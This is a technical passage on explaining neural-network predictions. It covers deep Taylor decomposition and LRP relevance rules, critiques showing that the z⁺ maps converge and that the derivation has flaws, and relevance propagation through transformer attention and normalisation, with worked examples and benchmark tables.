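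### Extending the method to deeper networks

In the network with one hidden layer, a neuron's relevance equals its value, so there is a simple formula to expand. In a deeper network, relevance also depends on the layers above. For example, a neuron that responds to pointed ears is relevant to the class "cat" only if neurons in those layers use its output as evidence for a cat. Expanding its relevance requires a formula that expresses it in terms of the layer below. Montavon and colleagues call such a formula a relevance model and propose two, both for networks that alternate ReLU neurons with pooling neurons. A pooling neuron combines the values of a group of ReLU neurons into one, such as their sum or maximum.

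**The min–max model** is a small network trained to predict the relevance Rₖ of pooling neuron k:

yⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢuᵢⱼ + aⱼ), where aⱼ = min(0, Σₗ Rₗuₗⱼ + dⱼ),

and the prediction is Σⱼ yⱼ. The weights u and the constants dⱼ come from training, which minimises the squared error of the prediction. The term aⱼ carries information down from the relevances Rₗ in the layer above. It acts as a bias that can only be zero or negative, and it switches off a feature that nothing in the upper layer supports. The model has the same form as the one-hidden-layer network, so the same rules apply if aⱼ counts as a constant. Its drawbacks are that someone has to train it, and that the scores conserve the output only as closely as its predictions match the true relevances.

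**The training-free model** avoids this work by assuming that the layer above used the z⁺ rule. Let pₖ be the value of pooling neuron k. Its relevance is then

Rₖ = (Σⱼ hⱼ) · cₖ · dₖ,

where

cₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ hⱼ and dₖ = Σₗ wₖₗ⁺Rₗ / (Σₘ pₘwₘₗ⁺).

The factor cₖ measures the pooled value relative to a simple sum, and dₖ, which is unrelated to the constants d in the min–max model, contains the information from the upper layer. If both factors are constant, the relevance is a fixed multiple of the sum of the hⱼ, as in the one-hidden-layer network. Each ReLU neuron then receives relevance in proportion to its value, and the earlier rules pass this relevance to the layer below.

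Neither factor is exactly constant in general. For sum pooling, cₖ is always 1. For max pooling over the values 3 and 1, it is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Doubling both values or swapping them leaves this ratio unchanged, but raising the 3 to 4 changes it to 0.8. Montavon and colleagues argue that independent changes in a large pool behave much like swaps, so the ratio should stay fairly stable. Under this treatment of max pooling, the neuron with the value 1 receives a quarter of the relevance, although it has no effect on the maximum. A later chapter by Samek and colleagues instead gives all the relevance to the neuron with the largest value.

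The argument for treating dₖ as constant is that pₖ is only one of many terms in its denominator. Suppose all the pooled values are 1, the weights are equal and the upper-layer relevances Rₗ stay fixed. If two neurons feed the upper neuron, doubling pₖ raises the denominator from 2 to 3 and reduces dₖ by a third. If 100 neurons feed it, the denominator rises from 100 to 101 and dₖ falls by about 1 per cent. So the assumption is more plausible when many neurons are active. But Rₗ also depends on pₖ, and this indirect effect may not be small.

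### Finding one digit beside another

Montavon and colleagues tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, placed side by side in a 28 × 56 pixel image. The network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Its target output was 100 if a digit from 0 to 3 was present and 0 if not, so every positive example had roughly the same amount of relevance to distribute.

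The first network had 400 hidden neurons, with biases constrained to be zero or negative. The comparison covered four methods: the w² rule, the bounded rule, sensitivity analysis (the squared derivatives that the ecologists used) and a single expansion at the nearest root. The root search stopped at the nearest point where the output was below a tenth of its original value, so a small part of the output could remain unexplained from the start.

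All four methods put most of the relevance on the correct digit, but the maps had different faults:

- Sensitivity analysis reacted strongly to some examples and weakly to others. It also highlighted the border of the image, which contained no information.
- The nearest-root expansion produced selective maps that missed parts of the digit.
- The w² rule produced similar maps that were blurred and slightly out of line with the strokes, as one might expect from a rule that ignores pixel values.
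- The bounded rule also blurred the digit, but covered all of it and followed its strokes.

Montavon and colleagues then made the network deeper. The first 400 neurons fed 100 pooling neurons in groups of four, which fed another 400 neurons, whose sum was the output. They applied the z⁺ rule in the upper layer and the bounded rule in the lower one. Sensitivity analysis and the nearest-root expansion now assigned some relevance to the distracting digit, and both versions of deep Taylor decomposition assigned less. The training-free maps looked about as good as those from the min–max model, which suggests that treating the two factors as constants did little visible harm in this small network.

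Across many examples, they also plotted the sum of the pixel scores against the output to check whether each method conserved the output, and used histograms to check for negative scores.

| Method, two-layer network | Added up to the output? | Negative scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | no | none |
| Nearest-root expansion | no, it lost much of the relevance | none |
| Deep Taylor, min–max model | nearly | none |
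| Deep Taylor, training-free model | yes | none |

Montavon and colleagues call scores consistent if they are never negative and add up to the output. They acknowledge that dividing the output equally among all the pixels, or assigning it all to the first pixel, would also be consistent. Deep Taylor decomposition is designed to meet both conditions, so meeting them is little evidence that its explanations are good.

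Requiring positive scores also assumes that no pixel counts against the prediction. Bach and colleagues had argued that giving all inputs scores of the same sign is unrealistic for many classification problems. In one example, they used LRP to explain a network's score for the class "6" on an image of a handwritten 2. The lower part of the digit received positive scores because it resembled a 6, while the arc at the top received negative scores, which a positive-only rule can't assign.

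The position of the maps is better evidence, because the experimenters knew which half of the image contained the target. But they judged the position by eye, and knowing the correct half doesn't show which strokes the network used.

### Heatmaps for CaffeNet and GoogleNet

Montavon and colleagues also applied the training-free model to CaffeNet and GoogleNet, two large image classifiers trained to recognise the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet challenge. They used the bounded rule in the first layer and the z⁺ rule in the others. The nearest-root search would have taken too long for networks of this size, so they compared the method only with sensitivity analysis.

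They left the networks unchanged, so they had to depart from the theory in two places. The derivation excludes positive biases, but some neurons had them. They treated each of these biases as an extra neuron that could receive relevance, so part of the output was not attributed to the pixels. They also skipped the normalisation layers, which rescale activations, on the backward pass.

Deep Taylor decomposition highlighted both frogs in one photograph, while sensitivity analysis gave more weight to the one on the left. In other pictures, deep Taylor decomposition highlighted a shark's dorsal fin and a cat's head, and assigned little relevance to the horizontal lines behind the cat. In an image of a volcano, relevance fell on both sides of the outline, which makes sense because an edge depends on the contrast between its two sides. The maps were more diffuse when sheep overlapped one another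 against a background of the same colour.

The maps for CaffeNet and GoogleNet were similar, but GoogleNet's showed finer detail, such as the V-shaped nose of a sheep. Montavon and colleagues take the similarity as evidence that the method works across architectures. However, the same propagation rules produced both sets of maps, which could also explain why they look alike.

All of this evidence is visual and comes from a few photographs. Montavon and colleagues ran no deletion test and instead referred readers to earlier experiments on similar methods. The maps show that the method is practical for large networks and often highlights recognisable objects. But, as in the ImageNet box test, the network may have relied on the background.

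The supplement to the 2015 preprint compares deep Taylor decomposition more critically with the original LRP rules. Deep Taylor decomposition produced similar maps for all the networks without tuning, whereas the best LRP settings varied between networks. For example, α = 2 and β = 1 worked well for CaffeNet but gave overly sparse maps for GoogleNet and many negative scores for the MNIST digits. However, the LRP maps were sharper and tended to assign less relevance to unimportant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues acknowledged these advantages and left explaining them to future work.

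### Later rules and networks that multiply

Researchers have since used the same framework to reinterpret other LRP rules. Samek and colleagues explain that the ε-rule corresponds to an expansion point between the origin and the input. For max(0, x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1), setting ε = 0.25 gives the expansion point (0.4, 0.2) and scores of 1.6 and −0.8. The relevance that the ε-rule loses, here 0.2, is the neuron's value at the expansion point, which isn't a root.

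The more recent γ-rule multiplies the positive weights by 1 + γ when it divides the relevance. In the same example, γ = 1 gives scores of 1.33 and −0.33, with a root at (0.67, 0.67). As γ grows, the scores move from the basic rule's 2 and −1 towards the z⁺ rule's 1 and 0. The αβ-rule has no such Taylor interpretation unless α = 1 and β = 0.

For image classifiers, Samek and colleagues recommend the basic rule near the output, the ε-rule in the fully connected layers, the γ-rule or αβ-rule in the convolutional layers, and the bounded rule at the pixels. They argue that the ε-rule and γ-rule produce less noise because their expansion points are closer to the input than the origin is. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest starting with α = 1 and β = 0 in every hidden layer. They also suggest tuning the rules if a task has an objective measure of explanation quality. The framework narrows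 the choice of rules, but the choice still depends partly on experiments.

Networks that multiply activations need another rule. An LSTM, which reads text one word at a time, multiplies a signal by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal passes through. Suppose the gate is 0.5, the signal is 4 and their product has a relevance of 2. Researchers have proposed three ways to divide it:

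- Give all 2 units to the signal.
- Give 1 unit each to the signal and the gate.
- Divide the relevance in proportion to their values, which gives 1.78 to the signal and 0.22 to the gate.

The first option corresponds to a root where the signal is zero and the gate is unchanged, just as expanding ab at (0, 5) assigned the entire product to a. Samek and colleagues report that this option clearly outperformed the other two on standard LSTMs, although other rules worked better on some customised versions. Attention in transformers raises a similar problem, discussed in a later section.

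Samek and colleagues used this rule to explain a model that answered questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. An LSTM processed each question and a convolutional network processed the image, and together they answered 93.3 per cent of the test questions correctly. For each of about 150,000 validation questions, Samek and colleagues recorded the three words with the highest scores under each method. On questions about whether two objects had the same shape, LRP selected the word "shape" 5,534 times and occlusion selected it 3,001 times. The three words that gradient × input selected most often were "object", "the" and "thing".

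The difference was smaller for questions about colour. Occlusion selected "color" 12,506 times, LRP 11,858 times and gradient × input 9,473 times. These counts are more informative than a few attractive heatmaps, because the model can hardly identify what kind of answer is needed without such words. But they test only whether a method finds one important word, not whether it assigns the right amount of relevance to each word.

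## Does Taylor's theorem justify deep Taylor decomposition?

Deep Taylor decomposition appealed to researchers partly because its rules seemed to follow from a theorem. Doubts arose when some of these rules produced almost the same map for every class. Researchers later asked whether the derivation itself was at fault.

### Maps that are the same for every class

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and comparing the maps before and after. Randomising the last layer changes the network's predictions, so a map that explains them should change too. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the backward pass, failed this test.

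Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that most methods with modified backpropagation rules fail the randomisation test. They compared maps using structural similarity (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. On the image classifier VGG-16, a group of methods including deep Taylor decomposition and LRP with the z⁺ rule kept an SSIM close to 1 even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers.

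They also kept the weights unchanged and explained a random class instead of the correct one. The same group of methods again had an SSIM very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical. Such a map can't show why the network scored one class higher than the other, though it may show where the network detected edges and textures.

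### Why the maps converge

For a given image, the shares of relevance that the z⁺ rule passes down from each layer form a matrix with no negative entries. The pixel scores are the product of these matrices and the relevance at the output.

Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the first neuron in the layer below and 30 per cent to the second. The second passes 40 per cent to the first neuron below and 60 per cent to the second. The table shows how one unit of relevance from each of two classes moves down through the layers.

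| Layers passed | Scores for class A | Scores for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.40 and 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61 and 0.39 | 0.52 and 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.572 and 0.428 | 0.570 and 0.430 |

Each layer multiplies the difference between the classes by 0.3, so after five layers the two explanations are almost the same.

Sixt and colleagues proved that this happens for any convergent sequence of non-negative matrices whose limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The columns of the first matrix can be pictured as arrows in the positive quadrant. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix produces non-negative combinations of these arrows, so the new arrows lie between the old ones. With each further layer, the arrows converge towards a single direction, c.

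The product therefore approaches a matrix of rank one, cγᵀ, which turns any relevance vector v into (γᵀv) · c. The layers near the output can then change only the number γᵀv, which sets the scale and sign of the whole map. People usually normalise a map before displaying it, which removes the scale.

Negative shares can prevent this. If the two neurons pass on shares of (2, −1) and (−1, 2), one layer increases the difference between the classes from 1 to 3. The basic LRP rule allows such shares, and its maps didn't converge. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance mix, and its maps didn't converge either. When Sixt and colleagues changed DeepLIFT to keep them separate, its maps converged too. This is good evidence that they had found the right mechanism.

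To measure the speed of convergence, they set the relevance of a late layer to two random vectors, passed both back through the network and computed the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. On VGG-16, the similarity exceeded 0.99 for the z⁺ rule and for LRP with α = 2 and β = 1, although the latter allows negative scores. Even in a network with only four convolutional and two fully connected layers, the median similarity for the z⁺ rule was above 0.999999. Convergence is slower across convolutional layers because each neuron there connects only to nearby positions.

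### Roots outside the linear region

The convergence result concerns the rules and doesn't identify an error in their derivation. Sixt and Landgraf looked for such an error by studying the exact procedure, which applies each expansion to the relevance that the previous one produced.

They first show that the root point must lie in the same linear region as the input, and that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge this region. A neuron's relevance depends on the layers above it, so a root that switches off one of those layers is invalid even if the neuron itself behaves linearly all the way to the root.

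For example, consider a network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron:

h₁ = max(0, x₁), h₂ = max(0, x₂) and f = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 2).

At (3, 1) the output is 2, and the z⁺ rule divides it 3:1, giving relevances of 1.5 to h₁ and 0.5 to h₂. For h₁, the rule then uses the root (0, 1), where h₁ is zero. But the output neuron's sum there is −1, so the neuron is off and the gradient of f is zero. The neuron already switches off when x₁ falls to 1. An actual Taylor expansion of h₁'s relevance at (0, 1) has zero slopes and assigns nothing to x₁, while the z⁺ rule assigns it 1.5.

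This problem is hidden in the training-free model because the relevance of h₁ is assumed to be a constant multiple of its value, here 0.5. Sixt and Landgraf accept that the multiple may be roughly constant within one linear region. It can't be constant everywhere, because a different input can change the output and therefore the amount of relevance to distribute. In the example, the multiple is zero at the root that the rule uses.

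They also object to using the origin as a root. Deep Taylor decomposition requires biases of zero or less so that the origin can serve as one. For a neuron such as max(0, x − 1), both the value and the slope are zero at the origin, so an expansion there explains nothing about the output at x = 3.

### Constant roots

Suppose the root points are valid and stay fixed when the input changes slightly. Sixt and Landgraf proved that the whole procedure then reduces to a single expansion. If the relevance at the root r is zero, the score of input i is

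∂f/∂xᵢ(x) · (xᵢ − rᵢ).

With a root at zero, this is gradient × input.

The same network shows why. Choosing the root (2, 0) for the output neuron gives h₁ a relevance of h₁ − 2 and h₂ a relevance of h₂. The next expansion differentiates these formulas, which removes the constant 2 and leaves only the network's own derivatives, both equal to 1. The scores at (3, 1) are 3 − 2 = 1 and 1 − 0 = 1, while the root (1, 1) would give 2 and 0. All these scores are the ordinary gradient, (1, 1), multiplied by the distance from the root.

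Using one fixed root for every input in a linear region is reasonable. It would save computation, since each region needs only one search, and the theory allows the root to jump at the boundary between regions. But the method was supposed to be more stable than the gradient, and fixed roots give it the same instability.

### Roots that move with the input

If the root depends on the input, the next expansion must also differentiate the root. Sixt and Landgraf showed that this derivative enters the scores and that the theory does not restrict it. One can therefore obtain any explanation by choosing how the root changes with the input.

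In the example, write the output neuron's root as (r₁, r₂), so that the relevance of h₁ is h₁ − r₁. Let the root vary as

r₁ = h₁ − 1 − A(h₁ − 3) − 2(1 − A)(h₂ − 1), with r₂ = 2 − r₁,

where A is any number. At (3, 1) the root is still (2, 0) and h₁ still has a relevance of 1. But this relevance now has a slope of A in x₁ and 2(1 − A) in x₂. It falls to zero at (2, 0.5), which is in the same linear region as the input and is therefore a valid root for the next expansion. Expanding there gives

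- x₁ a score of A · (3 − 2) = A, and
- x₂ a score of 2(1 − A) · (1 − 0.5) = 1 − A.

The scores add up to 1 whatever A is. Setting A = 1 gives scores of 1 and 0, the same as the constant root, while A = 100 gives 100 and −99. The relevance of h₂ needn't cancel these scores, because its expansion can use a different root.

The z⁺ rule gives one map for each image and class, but the same theory would have justified other rules with completely different maps. Deriving the z⁺ rule from this theory is therefore no reason to prefer it. Sixt and Landgraf point out that deep Taylor decomposition, unlike Shapley values, is not singled out by any set of properties.

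### Smooth activation functions

Replacing each ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus would remove the linear regions, and with them the restriction on root points. However, the first expansion puts a derivative of the network into the relevance, and the next expansion differentiates that relevance, which produces second derivatives. These are zero inside the linear regions of a ReLU network but remain in a smooth network, and Sixt and Landgraf showed that a network with n layers produces derivatives of order n.

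They point out that nobody knows how such chains of derivatives behave. One concern is that the derivatives can be large. For softplus with β = 10, which is fairly close to a ReLU, the second derivative at z = 0 is 2.5 and the fourth is −125. A first-order expansion at a distant root could also have a large remainder, and reducing it might take an unreasonable number of further terms.

### Testing the roots in a small network

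To find out whether the practical rules use valid roots, Sixt and Landgraf computed the roots explicitly for a network with ten inputs and three layers of ten ReLU neurons. The network was untrained, with random weights and no positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1 and compared the gradient at each input with the gradient at its root points.

If all the roots were valid, the two gradients would always match. For the γ-rule with γ = 1, they matched for only 38.70 per cent of the roots. They also failed to match for some roots under the basic rule, the w² rule and the z⁺ rule. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a linear region, so the true share of valid roots may be lower.

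For the γ-rule, 13.85 per cent of the roots also gave exactly the same network output as the original input. Comparing the input with such a root can't explain the output, because there is no difference to attribute.

One untrained network is enough to refute the claim that the rules always use valid roots, which was the test's purpose, but it is weak evidence about how often the rules fail in a trained image classifier. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth, but they didn't measure this.

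### Finding the right object for the wrong answer

Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) had reported better results for the z⁺ rule in *CLEVR-XAI*. They explained a model that, like the one in the previous section, answered questions about computer-generated scenes. They knew from how each scene was built which objects a question concerned, and the z⁺ maps concentrated on those objects. They suggested that the convergence problem might become serious only in very deep networks.

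Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a similar network about as accurate as the original. For each of 1,000 cases, they computed three relevance maps: one for the correct answer, one for a wrong answer of the same kind (such as "sphere" instead of "cube"), and one for the correct answer to a different question about the scene. The maps for the correct and wrong answers showed no visible difference, although the relevance moved to other objects when the question changed.

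The design of the network explains both findings. It combines every pair of image positions with a vector that represents the question, and learns to process them together. Activations are therefore strongest where the image matches the question, and the z⁺ rule traces these activations back to the right object. The question enters below the layers that compute the answer, so the map can depend on the question without depending on the answer.

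The z⁺ rule thus passes a test of location but does not explain the choice between "sphere" and "cube". Retraining only the final layers to give the opposite answers would barely change the map. The result and the measurement in the six-layer network both weaken the suggestion that convergence matters only at great depth.

### Mixing rules by layer

Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, recommended different rules for different layers. They used the basic rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. The resulting maps changed with the class being explained.

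Sixt and colleagues found that this helps only partly. On VGG-16, the basic rule preserves the differences between classes as far as the last convolutional layer. Below that layer, the αβ-rule applies and the convergence starts again. Changing the class can brighten one area of the map and darken another, but it can't change the pattern of details within an area. Sixt and Landgraf compare this to scaling a fixed map on a coarse grid, such as 8 × 8 cells if the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions.

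Such a map can still be useful. If a photograph has a cat on the left and a dog on the right, a map that brightens the left half for "cat" and the right half for "dog" correctly separates the two animals. The map can't show that the network recognised the cat by its ears rather than its whiskers if both are in the same cell.

On ResNet-50, the mixture didn't prevent convergence across the whole image. This network averages over all positions before its final layer, so every position starts with the same backward signal. Its last convolutional layers also have only 7 × 7 positions, so a few 3 × 3 filters can mix relevance from all of them.

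### Objections to the randomisation test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to develop LRP, defended methods that do badly on tests that randomise a network's upper layers. They ran a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred patches. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although these three gradient methods had done better on the randomisation test.

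They argue that the randomisation test rewards noise. For two patches with the same average score, SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, σ_AB is the covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. Two maps with a covariance of 0.5 have an SSIM of about 0.5, while two maps of unrelated noise have one of about 0.005. A method that ignored the network and drew random scores would therefore get an excellent mark. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may account for part of their success.

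Binder and colleagues also show that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. They give three reasons:

- If the lower layers don't respond to a part of the image, such as the smooth surface of a lake, the upper layers can't respond to it either, whatever their weights.
- Some networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones.
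- Strong activations usually still dominate under random weights. Take two equally large groups of inputs to a neuron, one with activations ten times those of the other. If the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's exceeds it with a probability of only about 3 per cent.

The test's outcome also depends on other details. Binder and colleagues cite earlier work in which integrated gradients failed when researchers compared the absolute values of the scores but passed when they kept the signs. Results also varied with the model and the task.

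These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. They are a weaker defence of the z⁺ rule, because its maps also stay nearly the same when it is used to explain a different class in an intact network. Maps for two classes should be somewhat similar, since the classes may share irrelevant regions and strong activations, but they shouldn't be nearly identical. The proof of convergence also doesn't depend on SSIM or random weights. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether a map changes at all under randomisation.

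### Using the rules without the derivation

The deletion results don't show that the derivation is sound, because removing high-scoring pixels can lower the output whether or not the root points were valid. A deletion test can also miss a map's failure to distinguish classes. If a photograph contains only a cat, a z⁺ map for "dog" still highlights the cat, and removing the highlighted pixels lowers the "cat" score just as effectively. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem partly because images in common datasets usually contain one object.

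The failed derivation also doesn't show that the rules mislead. The αβ-rule is older than its derivation from Taylor expansions, and its test results don't depend on that derivation. But users lose a reason to trust the rules in untested cases. This matters because researchers have cited the theory as a reason for that trust. Sixt and Landgraf quote the claim from a 2022 overview that LRP's theoretical basis makes it "a trustworthy and robust explanation method".

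*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that modified backpropagation reveals which information in the input the network used for its decision, rather than giving each input a score. This would fit the CLEVR result, where the maps highlighted the objects the question was about but didn't distinguish between answers. Sarpong and Commey list modified backpropagation rules among the choices that papers should state, because these rules can cause a method to fail the randomisation check.

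Sixt and colleagues accept that insensitivity to later layers may do little harm when low-level features are enough, for example in detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. But someone who wants to know why a network chose one diagnosis over another needs a map that differs between the two. Computing a second map for the rejected diagnosis would show whether it does, and takes only one more backward pass.

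## Linearising transformers by holding attention and normalisation fixed

The relevance rules of the last two sections suit networks that mostly add up weighted inputs. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply activations by one another and divide by them in every layer. Gradient × input breaks conservation at both operations. Several groups have fixed this by treating some of the network's internal quantities as constants when computing an explanation.

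### Attention and normalisation

A transformer keeps a vector for each token of its input. Each layer adds an update to these vectors, and the running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Feed-forward layers, or MLPs, update each position separately, while attention layers move information between positions.

An attention head compares a query, computed from the vector at the current position, with a key computed at each position it can read. Each comparison gives a matching score qᵢ. The softmax function, which classifiers use to compute class probabilities, turns the matching scores into attention weights pᵢ. The head then outputs a weighted average of the token vectors:

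y = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ.

(This formula leaves out a learned matrix that the head applies to the vectors, because it is linear and causes no difficulty.)

Normalisation layers keep the vectors at a stable size. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by √(Var + ε), where Var is their variance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

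### Where gradient × input loses the output

The simplest normalisation divides a vector by its length, x/‖x‖. At (3, 4) the length is 5, so the first output is 3/5 = 0.6. Its derivatives are 0.128 with respect to x₁ and −0.096 with respect to x₂. Gradient × input therefore gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to 0 instead of 0.6. Scaling both inputs by the same positive factor leaves the output unchanged, so the function is homogeneous of degree 0, and Euler's identity then makes the scores sum to 0. If the denominator is held fixed at 5, the first output becomes x₁/5, and the scores are 0.6 and 0.

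Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived how much of the total score is lost at a LayerNorm. The scores of its inputs add up to only ε/(ε + Var) times the sum of the scores of its outputs. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶, about a millionth of the total remains. Some of the signal bypasses the normalisation through the residual stream, so the whole explanation doesn't vanish at every such layer. But GPT-2, for example, also normalises the final residual stream just before it computes the logits, so the scores at that point sum to almost zero whatever the logit is.

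For attention, gradient × input can err in the other direction, giving a total larger than the output. Suppose a head reads two tokens with values 1 and 0, the query is 1.10, and each matching score is the token's value times the query. The matching scores are then 1.10 and 0, the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 0.75. Gradient × input assigns 0.96 to the first token, 0 to the second and 0.21 to the query, a total of 1.16. The total is too high because the first token affects the output through both its value and its attention weight, and the query also affects that weight. For centred inputs, Ali and colleagues proved that the excess is twice the covariance between the matching scores and the token values. The same formula gives the excess here, 2 × 0.206 = 0.41.

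### Treating the weights and denominators as constants

Ali and colleagues proposed treating the attention weights and normalisation denominators as constants when computing the explanation. This makes each layer linear, so the basic LRP rule applies, with the attention weights used as ordinary weights. In the example, the first token receives 0.75 and the query receives nothing. The same choice worked best for LSTMs, where all the relevance of a product went to the signal rather than the gate.

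Deep-learning libraries have a "detach" operation, which keeps a value in the forward pass but treats it as a constant in the backward pass. Detaching the attention weights and normalisation denominators and then running gradient × input gives the same scores as the rule, so nobody has to program the rule itself. Detaching also usually makes the calculation a little faster, because the backward pass has less to compute.

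Ali and colleagues first checked conservation on a film-review classifier and a digit classifier. With attention and normalisation both held fixed, the scores added up to roughly the output, and biases probably caused the remaining gaps. With plain gradient × input on the digit classifier, the sum of the scores was almost anticorrelated with the output.

They then ran a deletion test in reverse on nine datasets. For text, they started from a sentence of "unknown" placeholders, restored the real tokens in order of score, and measured the area under the correct class's probability curve, where a larger area is better. The table shows results for four of the datasets.

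| Held fixed | Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDB) | Emotions in tweets | Digits (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (gradient × input) | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 | 0.942 |
| Attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 | 0.942 |
| Denominators | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 | 0.948 |

Fixing both the attention weights and the normalisation denominators gave the best results on all nine datasets, but most of the gain came from the denominators. Fixing only the attention weights made the IMDB result slightly worse. Conservation may also be an unreliable guide to how well a method ranks features. On the digit images, the gradient × input scores were far from summing to the output, yet they ranked the parts of the image almost as well as the scores from the method that conserved.

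Ali and colleagues used the method to look for bias in DistilBERT, a small language model, trained here to classify film reviews. They explained the difference between the positive and negative outputs and compared the scores of people's names. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. Names such as "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed the output most strongly towards positive, while "chan" and "castro" were among those that pushed it furthest towards negative. These scores leave out any effect a name has on the attention weights.

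### Passing relevance through the softmax

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, objected that fixed attention weights cut the queries and keys out of the explanation. Their method expands the softmax at the actual matching scores instead. The derivative of the weight pⱼ with respect to qᵢ is pⱼ(1 − pᵢ) if i = j and −pⱼpᵢ otherwise. Multiplying by qᵢ and by the relevance per unit of pⱼ, then summing over j, gives

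R(qᵢ) = qᵢ · (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ Σⱼ R(pⱼ)).

This rule assigns the relevance it doesn't pass on to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues argue that a softmax should have one because it still outputs 1/N for each of N positions when all its inputs are zero, so part of the output isn't due to the inputs.

The head also multiplies attention weights by token values, which needs a separate rule. AttnLRP divides the relevance of a product equally among its factors. If a = 3 and b = 5, the relevance of the product ab is 15, and each factor gets 7.5. Achtibat and colleagues derived this equal split in two ways. The first uses Shapley values with a reference of zero. The second uses a first-order Taylor expansion at the input, which gives each factor 15. These shares add up to 15 too much, so half of the excess is subtracted from each.

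In the two-token example, the first token's value and its attention weight each receive 0.375. The softmax rule passes 0.10 of the weight's 0.375 to the matching score. That score is itself a product, so the token and the query get about 0.05 each.

| Method | First token | Second token | Query | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.96 | 0 | 0.21 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| Attention weights held fixed | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
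| AttnLRP | 0.43 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.75 |

The 0.27 missing from the last row is in the softmax's bias term. Setting the query to zero would make the two weights equal and lower the output to 0.5, so the query adds 0.25. Gradient × input comes closest to 0.25 in this case.

Both AttnLRP rules depend on details that don't affect the network's output. Adding 1 to both matching scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the softmax rule then assigns them relevances of 0.20 and −0.09 instead of 0.10 and 0. Kindermans and colleagues exposed the same weakness by shifting pixel values. The equal-split rule depends on how a product of three factors is grouped. Computing (ab)c gives half the relevance to c, while computing a(bc) gives half to a.

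For normalisation, Achtibat and colleagues kept the fixed denominator and derived it from a Taylor expansion at zero. There, each output has a nonzero slope only with respect to its own input, so that input receives all the relevance. However, the expansion is very inaccurate. Its slope is 1/√ε, or 1,000 for an ε of 10⁻⁶, whereas the ratio of output to input is about 1 when the variance is 1. The rule works only because it discards the very large bias term that results.

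The MLPs in a transformer contain another nonlinear function, often GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. At z = 1, GELU outputs 0.84 but its slope is 1.08, so gradient × input overstates the output. AttnLRP instead passes relevance through the nonlinear function unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that the early implementations by Ali and colleagues had no such rule for MLPs and applied LRP only inside the attention blocks.

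### Tests of AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens or image patches by score, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest, and measured the area between the two curves. For Mixtral 8x7b, a mixture-of-experts language model, they instead checked how often the highest-scoring token lay inside the correct answer to a reading-comprehension question. Larger numbers are better in every column.

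| Method | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | Image transformer ViT-B-16 | Mixtral, top token correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.05 | 1.23 | 1.54 | 0.68 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 9.79 | 1.61 | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| Attention and denominators held fixed | 7.85 | 1.72 | 2.53 | 0.50 |
| The same, with the γ-rule | – | – | 6.06 | – |
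| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 2.50 | 6.19 | 0.96 |

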